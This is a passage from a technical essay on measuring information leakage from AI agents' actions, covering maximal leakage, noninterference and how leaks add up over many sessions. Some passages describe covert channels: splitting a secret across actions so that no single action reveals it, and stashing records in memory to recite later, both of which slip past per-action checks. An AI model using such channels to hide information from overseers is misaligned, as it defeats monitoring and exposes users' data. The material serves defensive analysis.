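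However, a ratio of rewards can hide how much is at stake. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, gives the example of 1,000 users with random 10-digit binary passwords and a program that reveals one randomly chosen user's password. The chance of guessing all 1,000 passwords rises from 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1/2⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is 10 bits of leakage but of no practical importance. The leakage is also 10 bits when the observer has to guess only one password and may choose the user, but the chance of success then rises from 1/1,024 to 1.

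Alvim and colleagues therefore study the difference between the two rewards alongside the ratio. The difference is close to zero for the full set of passwords and about 0.999 for a single one. If the rewards are sums of money, an attacker would also compare the difference with the cost of an attack. But they concede that the difference can mislead too, since a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 seems far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, even though the differences are equal.

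### A limit on every guesser

An operator rarely knows what an observer wants, or what the observer already believes. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define a measure that needs neither. Their *maximal leakage* is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the action can raise the chance of guessing anything that depends on the hidden input, including things that depend on it only partly by chance. The definition ranges over infinitely many possible targets, but they prove that it equals a simple sum:

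L(X→A) = log₂ Σₐ max over x of p(a|x).

To calculate maximal leakage, we add up the largest entry in each column of the agent's policy table and take the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Only hidden inputs with a probability above zero count, but their exact probabilities don't matter. The reliable date-reading agent has a 1 in each of its two columns, so its maximal leakage is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

As long as every hidden input is possible, this quantity equals what computer security calls *min-capacity*, the largest min-entropy leakage under any prior. Equally likely inputs always produce this maximum. Under the Miracle Theorem, which Alvim and colleagues restate, min-capacity is an upper limit on g-leakage for every prior and every gain function with rewards from 0 to 1. Issa and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for any nonnegative rewards.

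The proof takes one line of algebra. Write m(a) for the largest entry in column a. Replacing each p(a|x) with m(a) can only increase the observer's expected reward, so

V_g(X|A) ≤ Σₐ m(a) × max over w of Σₓ p(x) g(w, x) = Σₐ m(a) × V_g(X).

Dividing by V_g(X) and taking logarithms gives the theorem. Because no entry in the table exceeds 1, the sum of the m(a) is at most n, the number of possible actions. Hence

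g-leakage ≤ L(X→A) ≤ log₂ n.

The number of possible actions therefore limits how much any observer gains from guessing, as well as the average number of bits revealed. A yes-or-no answer can at most double an observer's expected reward for guessing, whatever the observer wants to know and whatever the policy is. Issa and colleagues show that the limit stays the same if the observer makes several guesses, accepts an approximately correct guess, or chooses what to guess after seeing the action.

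The case in which min-entropy leakage was zero shows why it matters what the observer is trying to guess. Suppose the hidden input is a box in an archive, and the observer wants to find one particular letter inside it. The favoured box holds 9,207 letters and each of the other 1,023 boxes holds one. All 10,230 letters are equally likely, so the observer is 90% sure of the favoured box. The unreliable agent's answer about the box's date doesn't help anyone guess the box. But an observer trying to guess the letter can pick one from an early box after a "yes" and one from a late box after a "no", which raises the chance of success from 1/10,230 to 1.8/10,230. The logarithm of that increase, log₂ 1.8, is exactly the agent's maximal leakage.

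Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, and it can be larger by any factor. If the date-reading agent is wrong 49% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.0003 bits and the maximal leakage is about 0.029 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. An operator who wants to limit guessing therefore can't rely on measuring mutual information and multiplying it by a fixed safety factor.

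The guarantee is weak for anything that is already easy to guess. Doubling a chance of 1/1,024 is harmless, but doubling a chance of one half produces certainty. The date-reading agent does this for someone who only wants to know whether the record dates from before 1950. Issa and colleagues also show that the chance of a correct guess can rise by at most 1 − 1/2ᴸ, where L is the maximal leakage in bits. For 1 bit, the limit is 50 percentage points, which is exactly how much the date-reading agent raises the chance of guessing whether the record dates from before 1950.

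The theorem also fails if rewards can be negative. Suppose a correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess earns −1 and declining to guess earns 0. Without seeing an action, the observer should decline. An observer who sees the quoting agent's action can guess whenever the agent states a number. This raises the expected reward from 0 to 1/8, so the ratio is infinite, although the agent has only 129 possible actions. For rewards of this kind, the difference between the two expected rewards is the sensible measure.

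One drawback of ignoring the prior is that a record that turns up once in a million sessions can contribute as much to maximal leakage as one that turns up every day. Issa and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably estimate maximal leakage from a sample of sessions without knowing a minimum probability for the rarest hidden input, and that the number of samples required grows in inverse proportion to that minimum. An operator who can choose which records to feed the agent avoids this problem.

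The conditional form of maximal leakage uses the worst question an agent might receive, while mutual information averages over all the questions. If one question in a hundred asks for the record number, and the agent gives it but answers "OK" to every other question, the average leak is 0.1 bits and the conditional maximal leakage is 10 bits.

Maximal leakage can also make random noise look useless. If an agent adds noise to a hidden number, and both follow a normal distribution, Issa and colleagues find that the maximal leakage is infinite no matter how large the noise is, even though the mutual information is finite. Rounding limits maximal leakage better, since an agent that reports only a whole number from 0 to 100 leaks at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

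Maximal leakage is strict, but it averages over actions. Issa and colleagues assume an operator who can tolerate a disastrous action if it is rare enough. The agent that says "no" for only one record has a maximal leakage of 1 bit, yet its "no" identifies the record. For a single action, the corresponding limit on the factor is m(a)/p(a), which here is 1,024 for "no" and 1,024/1,023 for "yes". Someone who can't accept even a rare disclosure has to limit this factor for every action. Differential privacy is a stricter guarantee of this kind.

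### Fano's inequality

Sometimes the average is all an operator has. Fano's inequality turns it into a limit on guessing. Suppose someone tells the observer whether a guess at the record was right. That takes at most 1 bit. If the guess was right, no uncertainty remains, and if it was wrong, at most log₂(K − 1) bits remain, because K − 1 records are left. Writing P for the probability of error,

H(X|A) ≤ 1 + P log₂(K − 1).

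When all K records are equally likely, H(X|A) is log₂ K − I, where I is the mutual information. Solving for P and replacing K − 1 with K gives the usual form:

P ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ K.

For 1,024 records and an action that leaks 1 bit, the probability of error is at least 1 − 2/10, or 80%, so the observer may guess correctly at most 20% of the time. Counting gives a far tighter limit for a yes-or-no answer, with a success rate of at most 2/1,024, or about 0.2%.

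Rounding in the derivation accounts for a little of this gap. Without it, Fano's limit is 16.4%, and some agents reach that figure. An agent that names the correct record 16.4% of the time, and otherwise names a wrong one at random, leaks 1 bit on average. An observer who guesses the record it names will be right 16.4% of the time, so no argument based only on average leakage could rule this agent out. But such an agent needs 1,024 possible actions, and the counting limit is lower because it takes into account that an agent with two buttons has only two.

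Smith criticizes Fano's inequality for the same reason. For a program that reveals 5 of 32 digits, it puts the probability of error at 81% or more, when the true figure is above 99.999999%. But he also shows that the inequality can't be improved in general. For the one-in-eight program with a 128-digit key, it puts an observer's probability of error at 86.6% or more, which is close to the true figure of 87.5%.

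For free text, by contrast, Fano's inequality gives the tighter limit, because counting the possible responses doesn't give a useful limit. If an operator can show that a 200-token response leaks at most 1 bit on average, Fano's inequality still limits the success rate of guessing the hidden input to 20%.

### Choosing a measure

Whether the quoting agent or the period agent leaks more depends on the question. The figures below assume that all 1,024 records are equally likely, that two of the four periods fall before 1950, and that half of the records the quoting agent is willing to name are also from before 1950.

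| What someone wants to know | Measure | Quoting agent | Period agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does an observer learn on average? | mutual information | 1.42 bits | 2 bits |
| How likely is one guess at the record to succeed? | vulnerability after the action, or min-entropy leakage | 12.6% (7.0 bits) | 0.4% (2 bits) |
| How likely is an observer to know one part of the record, such as whether it dates from before 1950? | g-leakage with a reward for that part | 56%, up from 50% (0.17 bits) | 100%, up from 50% (1 bit) |
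| How much could the action help any guesser, whatever the target and prior? | maximal leakage | up to 129 times (7.0 bits) | up to 4 times (2 bits) |
| How much can the most revealing single action give away? | log₂ of the largest m(a)/p(a) | 10 bits | 2 bits |

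## When does an action reveal nothing?

If an agent behaves identically for every record, its operator doesn't need to choose a measure of leakage, because they all give zero. "Identically" has an exact meaning here. In the policy table, the rows for all records that the context leaves possible must be the same. In symbols, I(X;A|C) = 0 if and only if

p(a|x,c) = p(a|x′,c)

for every action a, every context c that can occur, and every two hidden inputs x and x′ that are possible in that context.

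To prove this, fix the context and compare each row with the average row, p(a|c), which gives the odds of each action for someone who doesn't know the record. For a record x, the gap between the two rows is

D(x) = Σₐ p(a|x,c) log₂ [p(a|x,c) / p(a|c)].

Mutual information is the average of these gaps, with each record weighted by its probability. For the date-reading agent that errs one time in ten, every row contains 0.9 and 0.1, and the average row contains 0.5 twice. Each gap is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.531 bits.

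A gap D(x) can't be negative. −D(x) is the average logarithm of the inverted fraction, which is at most the logarithm of that fraction's average. This average is at most 1 because p(a|c) adds up to 1 over all actions, so −D(x) is at most 0. D(x) equals 0 only if the fraction is 1 for every action that x can produce, which means the row for x is the average row.

A weighted average of such gaps is zero only if every gap with a positive weight is zero. So if nothing leaks, every possible record has the same row, which is the average row. Conversely, if all the rows are the same, they equal their average, so every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and nothing leaks.

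The probabilities of the records are only weights in this argument, so changing them can affect how much an action leaks but not whether it leaks, as long as the same records remain possible.

An agent that says "yes" to everything reveals nothing about the record, and neither does a language model that responds to every tool result with the same joke. The action can also vary at random, as when an agent tosses a coin to choose its answer, as long as the probabilities don't depend on the record. A card player who bluffs with the same probability whatever the hand uses this principle deliberately.

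### Perfect secrecy and noninterference

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied this condition in ciphers and called it *perfect secrecy*. A cipher has perfect secrecy if an eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted message considers each possible message exactly as likely as before. Shannon proved that this happens only when the probability of each encrypted text is the same for every message.

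The date-reading agent with a private ten-sided die could achieve perfect secrecy by tossing a fair coin instead. If it swaps "yes" and "no" whenever the coin lands heads, early and late records both produce a "yes" half the time. The toss is the cipher's key, so an ally who saw it can work out whether the record is early or late, while nobody else learns anything from the answer. Shannon also showed that the key must contain at least as much uncertainty as the message it hides. One coin toss hides one bit, so an agent needs ten tosses to send an ally a 10-bit record number in secret. An agent that doesn't want anyone to decode its action needs no key, because it can say "yes" every time.

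The lecture slides *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014) describe a small anonymous-messaging system in which two computers share a private coin toss and one of them wants to send a 1. Both announce the toss as a 0 or a 1, but the sender announces the opposite of what the coin showed. The announcements always differ, so everyone knows that someone has sent a 1. If the coin is fair, the announcements reveal nothing to anyone else about which computer it was, but a biased coin leaks some information. In the slides, the coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, so the two possible pairs of announcements have probabilities (⅔, ⅓) if one computer is the sender and (⅓, ⅔) if the other is. If both computers are equally likely to be the sender, the announcements leak 0.082 bits about which one it was.

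Computer security has its own version of the condition, called *noninterference*. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) say that one group of a computer's users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Formally, for any sequence of commands, deleting all those the first group gave must not change what any member of the second group sees afterwards. For example, suppose a file doesn't exist at the start, and the commands for creating and changing it do not interfere with a particular user. The system must then always report to that user that the file doesn't exist, even after someone has created it.

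Goguen and Meseguer's machine is deterministic, so each row of its table contains a single 1, and rows with the same output are identical. In lecture slides on information flow, Chong traces essentially the same definition to Cohen's 1976 work. Under Cohen's definition, an output depends on an input if two runs that differ only in that input can produce different outputs.

A program can read a secret and still produce output that doesn't depend on the secret. The lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* give a function that returns y + y if a secret number x is positive and 2 × y if it isn't. The function checks x on every run, but the value it returns reveals nothing about x. Similarly, an agent can read a record and reason about it without revealing any of it, as long as the observer can't see the reasoning and the probability of each final action doesn't depend on what the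 record contains.

*Nondeducibility* requires only that no action ever rule out a possible secret, so an agent that acts at random can meet this standard and still reveal almost everything. In an example from the slides, someone reads a secret file one letter at a time, and the system returns the true letter 99.9% of the time and a random letter otherwise. The reader can never rule out any letter, but if all 26 letters are equally likely, each reading reveals about 4.68 of the 4.70 bits in a letter. The system fails the stricter zero-leakage condition, which compares the probabilities themselves.

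The condition is hard to check for a language model. According to the slides, nobody can enforce noninterference by watching a program run and stopping forbidden steps, because noninterference concerns how the program behaves on different inputs, and a single run shows only one of them. Developers who secure agents therefore tend to assume that any action could reveal anything the model has read. In the usual method, as *SPA* (2026) describes it, a label records the sensitivity of what the model has read so far, and the system checks every later tool call against this label and blocks calls that break the rules. The system treats an agent that has read a secret record and says "yes" to everything the same as one that copies out the record. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls it an open challenge to track more precisely how information moves through a language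 model.

An operator can also test an agent by giving it different records and comparing what it does. This can find a leak but can't prove that the leakage is exactly zero. For example, an agent that says "yes" to all early records and to 99% of late ones has about a 5% chance of saying "yes" to 300 late records in a row. If early and late records are equally common, that agent leaks only 0.005 bits per answer on average, but whenever it says "no", it reveals that the record is late.

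### Inputs that lead to the same behaviour

Noninterference is too strict for many purposes. A login program has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords, and an agent that looks up a date for someone has to give an answer that depends on the date. But even when the rows of a policy table are not all the same, some of them may be identical to each other.

Hidden inputs with identical rows form a class, and an observer can learn only about the class, never about which member of it the agent read. To see why, compare two records before and after an action:

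p(x|a,c) / p(x′|a,c) = [p(x|c) / p(x′|c)] × [p(a|x,c) / p(a|x′,c)].

If x and x′ belong to the same class, the last fraction is 1. A record that was three times as likely as another member of its class before the action is still three times as likely after it. The leak therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the class, and for a deterministic agent the two are equal.

The date-reading agent divides the 1,024 records into two classes of 512. The quoting agent states the record's number if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise declines to answer, so it divides the records into 129 classes. Each of the 128 records it names is its own class, and the other 896 form a single class. People whose records are among the 128 therefore lose all their privacy, while the rest lose very little.

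Morgan's *A nondeterministic lattice of information* credits Landauer and Redmond (1993) with using such classes to describe the security of deterministic programs. The classes also make it easy to see what two answers reveal together. Suppose one deterministic agent says whether the record is from before 1950, another says whether its number is even, and half of each date group has even numbers. An observer who sees both answers can distinguish four classes of 256 records each.

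Operators who can't require that actions reveal nothing can instead decide which classes an observer may learn about and require identical rows within each class. A date-reading agent whose spelling of "yes" depends on the record breaks this rule, because the spelling distinguishes between members of the same class. Security researchers call this permission to reveal some information *declassification*. *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* describes it as impractical for large programs because programmers would have to write too many rules and users often have to decide what may be revealed.

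### Informational cascades

People sometimes stop revealing what they know even though they aren't trying to hide it. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gives an example in which 100 people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private hint, which may be wrong, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the hints favour restaurant B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A.

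The second person can work out what the first person's hint was. It cancels out the second person's own hint in favour of B, leaving the 51% chance that A is better, so the second person also goes to A. The second person would have gone there with a hint in favour of A too, so the third person learns nothing about the second hint from that choice and faces the same decision as the second. All 100 people end up in restaurant A, although their hints together make it practically certain that B is better.

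*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as occurring when a person's action does not depend on their private signal. If some signals would lead a person to adopt a product and others to reject it, the decision reveals only which of these two groups the signal was in, as with the classes of records. If every possible signal would lead to the same decision, the decision reveals nothing about the signal.

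In a simple model, a product costs ½ and is worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability. Each person receives a private signal, good or bad, that is correct with probability p = 0.8, and sees whether each earlier person bought the product. The first person follows their signal, so their choice reveals the whole signal, which is 1 bit.

Suppose the first person adopts. If the second person has a good signal, they adopt too. If they have a bad signal, the two signals cancel out and they toss a coin. The second choice therefore reveals only 0.31 bits about the second signal, out of 0.90 bits of uncertainty. If the second person adopts, the third person and everyone after them should adopt even with a bad signal, so their choices reveal 0 bits about their signals.

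Cascades start quickly. If each person's signal is correct with probability p, the chance that no cascade has begun after two people is p − p². When p is 80%, that chance is 16% after two people and about 0.01% after ten, and one cascade in seven settles on the wrong choice. If people could see earlier signals as well as earlier choices, a long enough run of contrary signals would change everyone's behaviour. Banerjee suggests that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice, so that the first few people's choices would carry information.

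These zeros apply to an observer who has watched the whole queue, because the earlier choices are part of the visible context. Someone who sees only one person far down the queue does learn about that person's signal, even though the person ignored it, because the product's value influenced both the signal and the choice. Adoption suggests that the product is good, and a good product makes a good signal more likely. With p = 0.8, the person's choice matches their signal 71% of the time, so it reveals 0.14 bits to this observer. A finding of zero leakage may therefore not hold for an observer who knows less.

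### Does an unchanging answer prove that nothing leaked?

When every line of a log shows the same answer, an operator can safely conclude that the agent has revealed nothing only if the log is complete and includes everything that observers can see.

A log may be incomplete because someone has filtered it. For example, developers often train models only on trajectories that a grader has marked correct. Suppose a tool returns a record, and an agent always answers "yes" when asked whether the record dates from before 1950. The agent's policy leaks nothing about the record, but the grader has access to the record and discards the trajectory if the date is 1950 or later. Anyone who knows about the filter can therefore infer that the tool returned a pre-1950 record in every remaining trajectory. This reveals 1 bit per remaining trajectory if half of all records are from before 1950, and 6.6 bits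 if only one in a hundred is.

The information comes from the grader. Writing G for the decision to keep or discard, the chain rule gives

I(X;A,G|C) = I(X;A|C) + I(X;G|A,C).

The first term on the right is zero, and the second is 1 bit when half the records are early. If an agent instead tosses a coin to choose between "yes" and "no", the filter keeps the half of its trajectories in which the coin happened to give the right answer. The surviving answers match the records perfectly, as if the agent had read the dates, even if it has no access to the lookup tool. By the data-processing inequality, a filter that uses only the question and the answer, such as one that removes badly formatted replies, adds no information about the record.

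Two actions can also reveal together what neither reveals alone. Suppose an agent posts a list of two options, "early" and "late", in random order, and then sends a message giving the position of the correct option. The four cases below are equally likely.

| Record | Option listed first | Position in the second message |
|---|---|---|
| early | early | 1 |
| early | late | 2 |
| late | early | 2 |
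| late | late | 1 |

The order of the list is random, so it reveals nothing about the record. The second message is a 1 half the time for both early and late records, so it reveals nothing on its own either. Someone who sees both can tell whether the record is early or late. This pattern is called *exclusive-or*, in which the result depends on whether two binary digits are the same or different. The list is the key to a cipher, and the second message is the encrypted text. In chain rule notation, I(X;A₁|C) = 0 but I(X;A₂|C,A₁) = 1 bit, because the first action becomes part of the context for the second. With more coin tosses, an agent could spread one bit over ten actions so that any nine of them reveal nothing.

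*Non-interference and Non-deducibility* has a similar example with ordinary arithmetic. A program has two secret numbers, x and y, and outputs x + y and x − y. Neither result alone rules out any value of x, but adding them gives 2x. Goguen and Meseguer say that their approach doesn't address this *aggregation problem*, in which users infer something forbidden from several things they are allowed to know. An operator who tests an agent's actions one at a time will also miss such leaks, so the operator has to compare the probabilities of whole sequences of actions.

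An agent may also give the same answer every time but take different steps to reach it. For example, it might reply "Request received" to everyone but fetch a scanned copy first if the record is early. An observer who sees the extra request learns the full bit about the date. One who sees only the delay, and misjudges it a quarter of the time because the network is slow, still learns 0.19 bits.

Goguen and Meseguer assume that everything the system tells its users passes through a single output function, but they acknowledge that users may learn things in other ways. Counting delays and missing steps as outputs extends noninterference to cover them, but *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* warns that this makes the description of the system very complex. Shannon addressed a similar objection to perfect secrecy, that an eavesdropper at least learns that someone has sent a message. His answer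 was to encrypt and send a blank when there was no message. The agent could similarly fetch a scanned copy every time, whether or not it needs one.

A security rule can reveal information by blocking an action. Suppose an agent opens a medical file only when the first record it reads mentions an illness, and a rule then blocks its next call to an outside website. The website's operator never sees the medical file, but if they expected a call, its absence suggests that the first record mentioned an illness.

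An action can be informative without changing an observer's best guess, so an operator who measures leakage by whether guesses improve can miss it. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that a record is early rather than late, and an agent reports which it is with 80% accuracy. The observer should guess "early" after either answer and is still right 90% of the time, but the answer reveals 0.105 bits about the date. If the agent answers twice and its errors are independent, two "late" answers make a late record more likely than an early one, and the observer's overall success rate rises to 92.8%.

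A min-entropy leakage of zero under one prior therefore doesn't always prove that the rows are identical. *Quantitative approaches to information protection* notes that zero leakage under every prior does prove it, and that checking equally likely inputs is enough because they give the highest leakage. With equal odds, this agent's leak is obvious, since its answer raises the chance of guessing the date correctly from 50% to 80%, a min-entropy leakage of 0.68 bits.

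## How does leakage add up over many trajectories?

A thousand yes-or-no answers can reveal 1,000 bits, 10 bits or a single bit, depending on what the agent read before each answer and what the questions were. The chain rule, which splits one answer into its tokens, also splits a series of trajectories. Write A₁, …, Aₙ for the actions, X for everything hidden in the n trajectories and C for all the visible contexts:

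I(X;A₁,…,Aₙ|C) = I(X;A₁|C) + I(X;A₂|C,A₁) + … + I(X;Aₙ|C,A₁,…,Aₙ₋₁).

Each term is the information one more action adds for an observer who remembers all the earlier ones. Operators usually measure a simpler quantity, I(X;Aᵢ|C), which is the leak from each action on its own. The sum of these leaks can be higher or lower than the true total.

It can't be too low if the actions are independent of one another once X and C are fixed, which means that the agent makes its random choices afresh each time. In that case H(A₁,…,Aₙ|X,C) is exactly the sum of the separate noise terms H(Aᵢ|X,C). The joint entropy H(A₁,…,Aₙ|C) is never more than the sum of the separate entropies H(Aᵢ|C). Subtracting one from the other gives

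I(X;A₁,…,Aₙ|C) ≤ I(X;A₁|C) + … + I(X;Aₙ|C).

Wu, Issa and colleagues (2020) note in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* that the same holds for maximal leakage. They call both results weak because, if an observer keeps looking at the same secret, the sum generally grows without limit, while the true total can't exceed the uncertainty about the secret.

If one random choice affects several actions, the sum of their separate leakages can be lower than the total, as with the shuffled list and the position message, which reveal 0 bits each and 1 bit together. Memory causes a related problem. Suppose an agent reads a record, replies "OK", saves the record to a notes file and recites it a week later. The "OK" passes any test for zero leakage. *Observer-Quotient Security* (Alpay and Sarıoğlu, 2026) calls a change inside a system that observers can't yet see a hidden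 continuation, and warns that a proof covering one step may not control later leakage.

The counting bound still holds for an agent with memory. If each action has k possible values, there are kⁿ possible sequences of n actions, so n actions reveal at most n log₂ k bits. The count has to include every message that depends on the hidden inputs. If someone who has seen one record writes the question for the next session, that question also counts as an action.

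### A new record each time

Suppose the date-reading agent, which errs one time in ten, handles a million sessions, and in each one the tool returns a record drawn independently from the same 1,024. The sessions are then independent, so the total leakage is exactly the sum over sessions, a million times 0.531 bits, or 531,000 bits. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024), in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, follow Issa and colleagues in treating this additivity as an axiom for any reasonable measure of overall leakage.

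This total is spread over a million sessions, which began with 10 million bits of uncertainty between them. In any one session, the observer still lacks about 9.47 of the 10 bits needed to identify the record. The other 999,999 sessions do not increase the exposure of someone whose record came up only once.

Rare disclosures become routine as the number of sessions grows. Over a million sessions, the agent that says "no" for only one record does so about 977 times, and each "no" identifies the record. Those sessions account for nearly 9,800 of the roughly 11,200 bits that leak.

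The total also doesn't show whose information leaked. An agent with memory could use its yes-or-no answers in ten later sessions to reveal the ten binary digits of one person's record number. The total would be 10 bits, the same as for ten honest answers about ten people's dates, but all 10 bits would be about one person. An operator who wants to protect individuals therefore has to ensure that each action depends only on the record from its own session.

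### Many records from one database

Records from the same database often resemble one another, and an observer who doesn't know what the database contains can learn about it from an agent's answers about its records. Suppose an archive is equally likely to be mostly early, with 90% of its records from before 1950, or mostly late, with 10% from before 1950. A tool draws records at random, and a reliable agent says whether each is from before 1950.

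Before the first answer, every record has an even chance of being early. If the agent says "yes", the observer becomes 90% sure that the archive is mostly early, and the chance that the next record is early rises to

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

The first answer thus reveals 0.32 bits about the date of a record that the agent hasn't read yet, so the second answer adds only the remaining 0.68 bits. After many answers the observer knows the type of archive, and each further answer adds 0.469 bits, the entropy of a 90:10 event. A thousand answers reveal at most 470 bits, of which 1 bit concerns the archive as a whole.

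So resemblance between records lowers the total leak, but it also exposes records that the agent never opened. An observer who has seen enough answers can guess the date of any other record in the archive with 90% accuracy instead of 50%, which is a leak of 0.531 bits about a record the agent never acted on. The sum of the separate leaks is still an upper limit on the leak about all the records together, provided the agent's random choices are fresh. But an observer can learn more about a single record than the action on that record leaks.

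### The same question about the same record

Boreale and Paolini describe an online service that adds random noise to its answers but lets users ask the same query many times. Repeating a query lets users work out more accurate answers, but it also lets an adversary remove enough of the noise to learn something valuable about the secret. Adding up the separate leaks greatly overstates what the adversary gains, and a counting argument gives a much tighter limit.

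Suppose an observer asks the agent the same yes-or-no question about the same record n times, and the agent's errors are independent. If the agent says "yes" with probability p for this record, the probability of a particular sequence with m "yes" answers is pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, regardless of their order. Given m, all orders are therefore equally likely whichever record the agent has read, so an observer who knows m learns nothing more about the record from the order.

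The argument is the same for k possible actions, where the tally lists how often each one occurred. Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini, in *Asymptotic Information Leakage under One-Try Attacks*, give the exact number of possible tallies, which is the binomial coefficient "n + k − 1 choose k − 1". A simpler limit is easy to derive. Each of the first k − 1 counts is a whole number from 0 to n, and the last count is whatever remains, so there can be no more than (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ tallies. Hence

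I(X;A₁,…,Aₙ|C) ≤ (k − 1) log₂(n + 1).

For 1,000 repeated yes-or-no answers, this gives a bound of log₂ 1,001, or 9.97 bits, instead of 1,000 bits. A million answers give at most 19.9 bits. Because the bound depends only on the number of possible outcomes, it also applies to min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage.

Timing attacks on decryption devices are a close parallel from computer security. A common defence, blinding, makes the device work on a randomly disguised message that the attacker doesn't know, so each running time is a noisy reading of the same secret key. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, bound the min-entropy leakage from such attacks. They also study a second defence, bucketing, which delays each result so that only a few running times are possible. With five possible times, a million timings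 can reveal at most 80 bits of a 1,024-bit key by the simple formula, or 75 by the exact count.

The value of k has to be the number of actions that an observer can distinguish. *An Evaluation of Bucketing* tested two implementations for Java programs, one inside the application and one inside the operating system. Both released their results within an interval after each planned moment instead of exactly on it, which gave an observer many more distinguishable times and raised the leakage bound. Spelling has the same effect on a language model's answers. If the agent can write "yes" and "no" in eight ways in total, instead of choosing between two buttons, the exact limit for 1,000 repetitions rises from 9.97 bits to 57.5.

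The tally bound also fails if the agent knows which repetition it is on. Such an agent could answer the first request with the first binary digit of a long document, the second request with the second digit, and so on, revealing 1,000 bits in 1,000 answers. An agent that saves its first answer and repeats it every time leaks nothing more after that. If an operator relies on noise to protect a record, the agent should therefore draw the noise once per record, not once per answer.

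For many agents the true total is far below even the tally bound. These are the figures for the date-reading agent that errs one time in ten, when half the records are early:

| Times asked | Sum of separate leaks (bits) | Tally bound (bits) | True total (bits) | Chance that the best guess at the period is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.53 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.58 | 0.74 | 10% |
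| 3 | 1.59 | 2 | 0.86 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 2.66 | 2.58 | 0.96 | 0.86% |
| 10 | 5.31 | 3.46 | 0.997 | 0.09% |

The second answer adds 0.21 bits but doesn't make the best guess more accurate. If it agrees with the first, the observer becomes more confident in the same guess, and if it disagrees, the observer is back to even odds.

### Where the total stops

The total in this table never exceeds 1 bit, however often the observer repeats the question, because this agent has only two classes of records and repetition can't separate records in the same class. Wu and colleagues prove that the total always approaches the entropy of the class. Boreale and colleagues prove the matching result for guessing. If all secrets are equally likely, the chance of naming the right one approaches the number of classes divided by the number of secrets, which is 2/1,024 here.

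They apply this to a standard decryption method, assuming that its running time depends only on how many 1s the secret key contains. A 1,024-bit key can contain from 0 to 1,024 ones, so there are at most 1,025 classes. The min-entropy leakage to an attacker who doesn't know the messages is therefore at most log₂ 1,025, or just over 10 bits, no matter how many timings the attacker observes.

The tally bound becomes useful when every record has a slightly different row. Suppose records are numbered from 0 to 1,023, and an agent says "yes" with a probability equal to the record's number divided by 1,023. All the rows differ, so the total leakage can eventually reach the full 10 bits. A single answer leaks about 0.28 bits. For 1,000 answers, adding up the single-answer leakage gives 279 bits, the tally bound is 9.97 bits, and the true total is about 4.4 bits. Gaining one more bit takes about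 four times as many answers, because quadrupling a sample halves its margin of error. Telling apart two neighbouring records near the middle of the range takes several million answers.

How fast the total approaches its limit depends on the two classes that are hardest to tell apart. The measure of this is *Chernoff information*, which for two rows p and q is

−log₂ [min over λ from 0 to 1 of Σₐ p(a)^λ q(a)^(1−λ)].

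Wu and colleagues prove that the gap between the total leakage after n trajectories and its limit shrinks roughly as 2⁻ⁿᴰ, where D is the smallest Chernoff information between any two classes. The same D sets the rate for both mutual information and maximal leakage, although their limits can differ. Taylor and colleagues extend the result to a wider family of measures, including g-leakage, for which they prove that the gap shrinks at least this fast.

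For the date-reading agent, the sum is smallest at λ = ½, where it equals 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, so in the long run each further answer multiplies the remaining gap by about 0.6. An agent that is wrong 49% of the time leaks only 0.0003 bits per answer. An observer then needs about 24,000 answers to cut their error to 0.1%, which may not be much protection against someone who can automate the question.

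Boreale and colleagues also apply their results to Crowds, a system that hides who sent a message by passing it among its users at random before delivery. Their example has 20 honest users and an attacker who controls five other machines. If all 20 users are equally likely to be the sender, an honest user who passes a message to one of the attacker's machines is the true sender with probability 46.8%, and each of the other 19 is the sender with probability 2.8%. They calculate that if the same person keeps sending, the attacker's error will be below 1% after 1,000 such observations.

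That many observations are guaranteed to be enough for the attacker, but fewer may also be enough, so a defender can't treat the figure as a safe number of messages. After n observations, the chance that a particular innocent user looks at least as suspicious as the sender is at most 0.733ⁿ. Summing this bound over 19 innocent users puts the error below 1% after 25 observations already.

One pair of nearly identical classes can make leakage approach its limit extremely slowly while giving the secret little protection. In another of Boreale and colleagues' examples, a secret has four possible values. Two account for almost all the probability, and the other two each have a probability of one in a billion. One of the rare values produces almost the same outputs as a common one, and telling them apart would take tens of billions of runs. But after 350 runs, an observer who ignores that rare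 value will be wrong only about twice in a billion.

### Different questions about the same record

The tally bound doesn't apply when the questions change. An observer who wants to identify one of 1,024 records can ask whether the first binary digit of its number is a 1, then whether the second is, and so on. Each answer halves the number of remaining records, which adds one bit, so ten answers identify the record. Ten answers to the same yes-or-no question would reveal at most 3.46 bits. With different questions, the limit is the smaller of n log₂ k and the observer's initial uncertainty, H(X|C).

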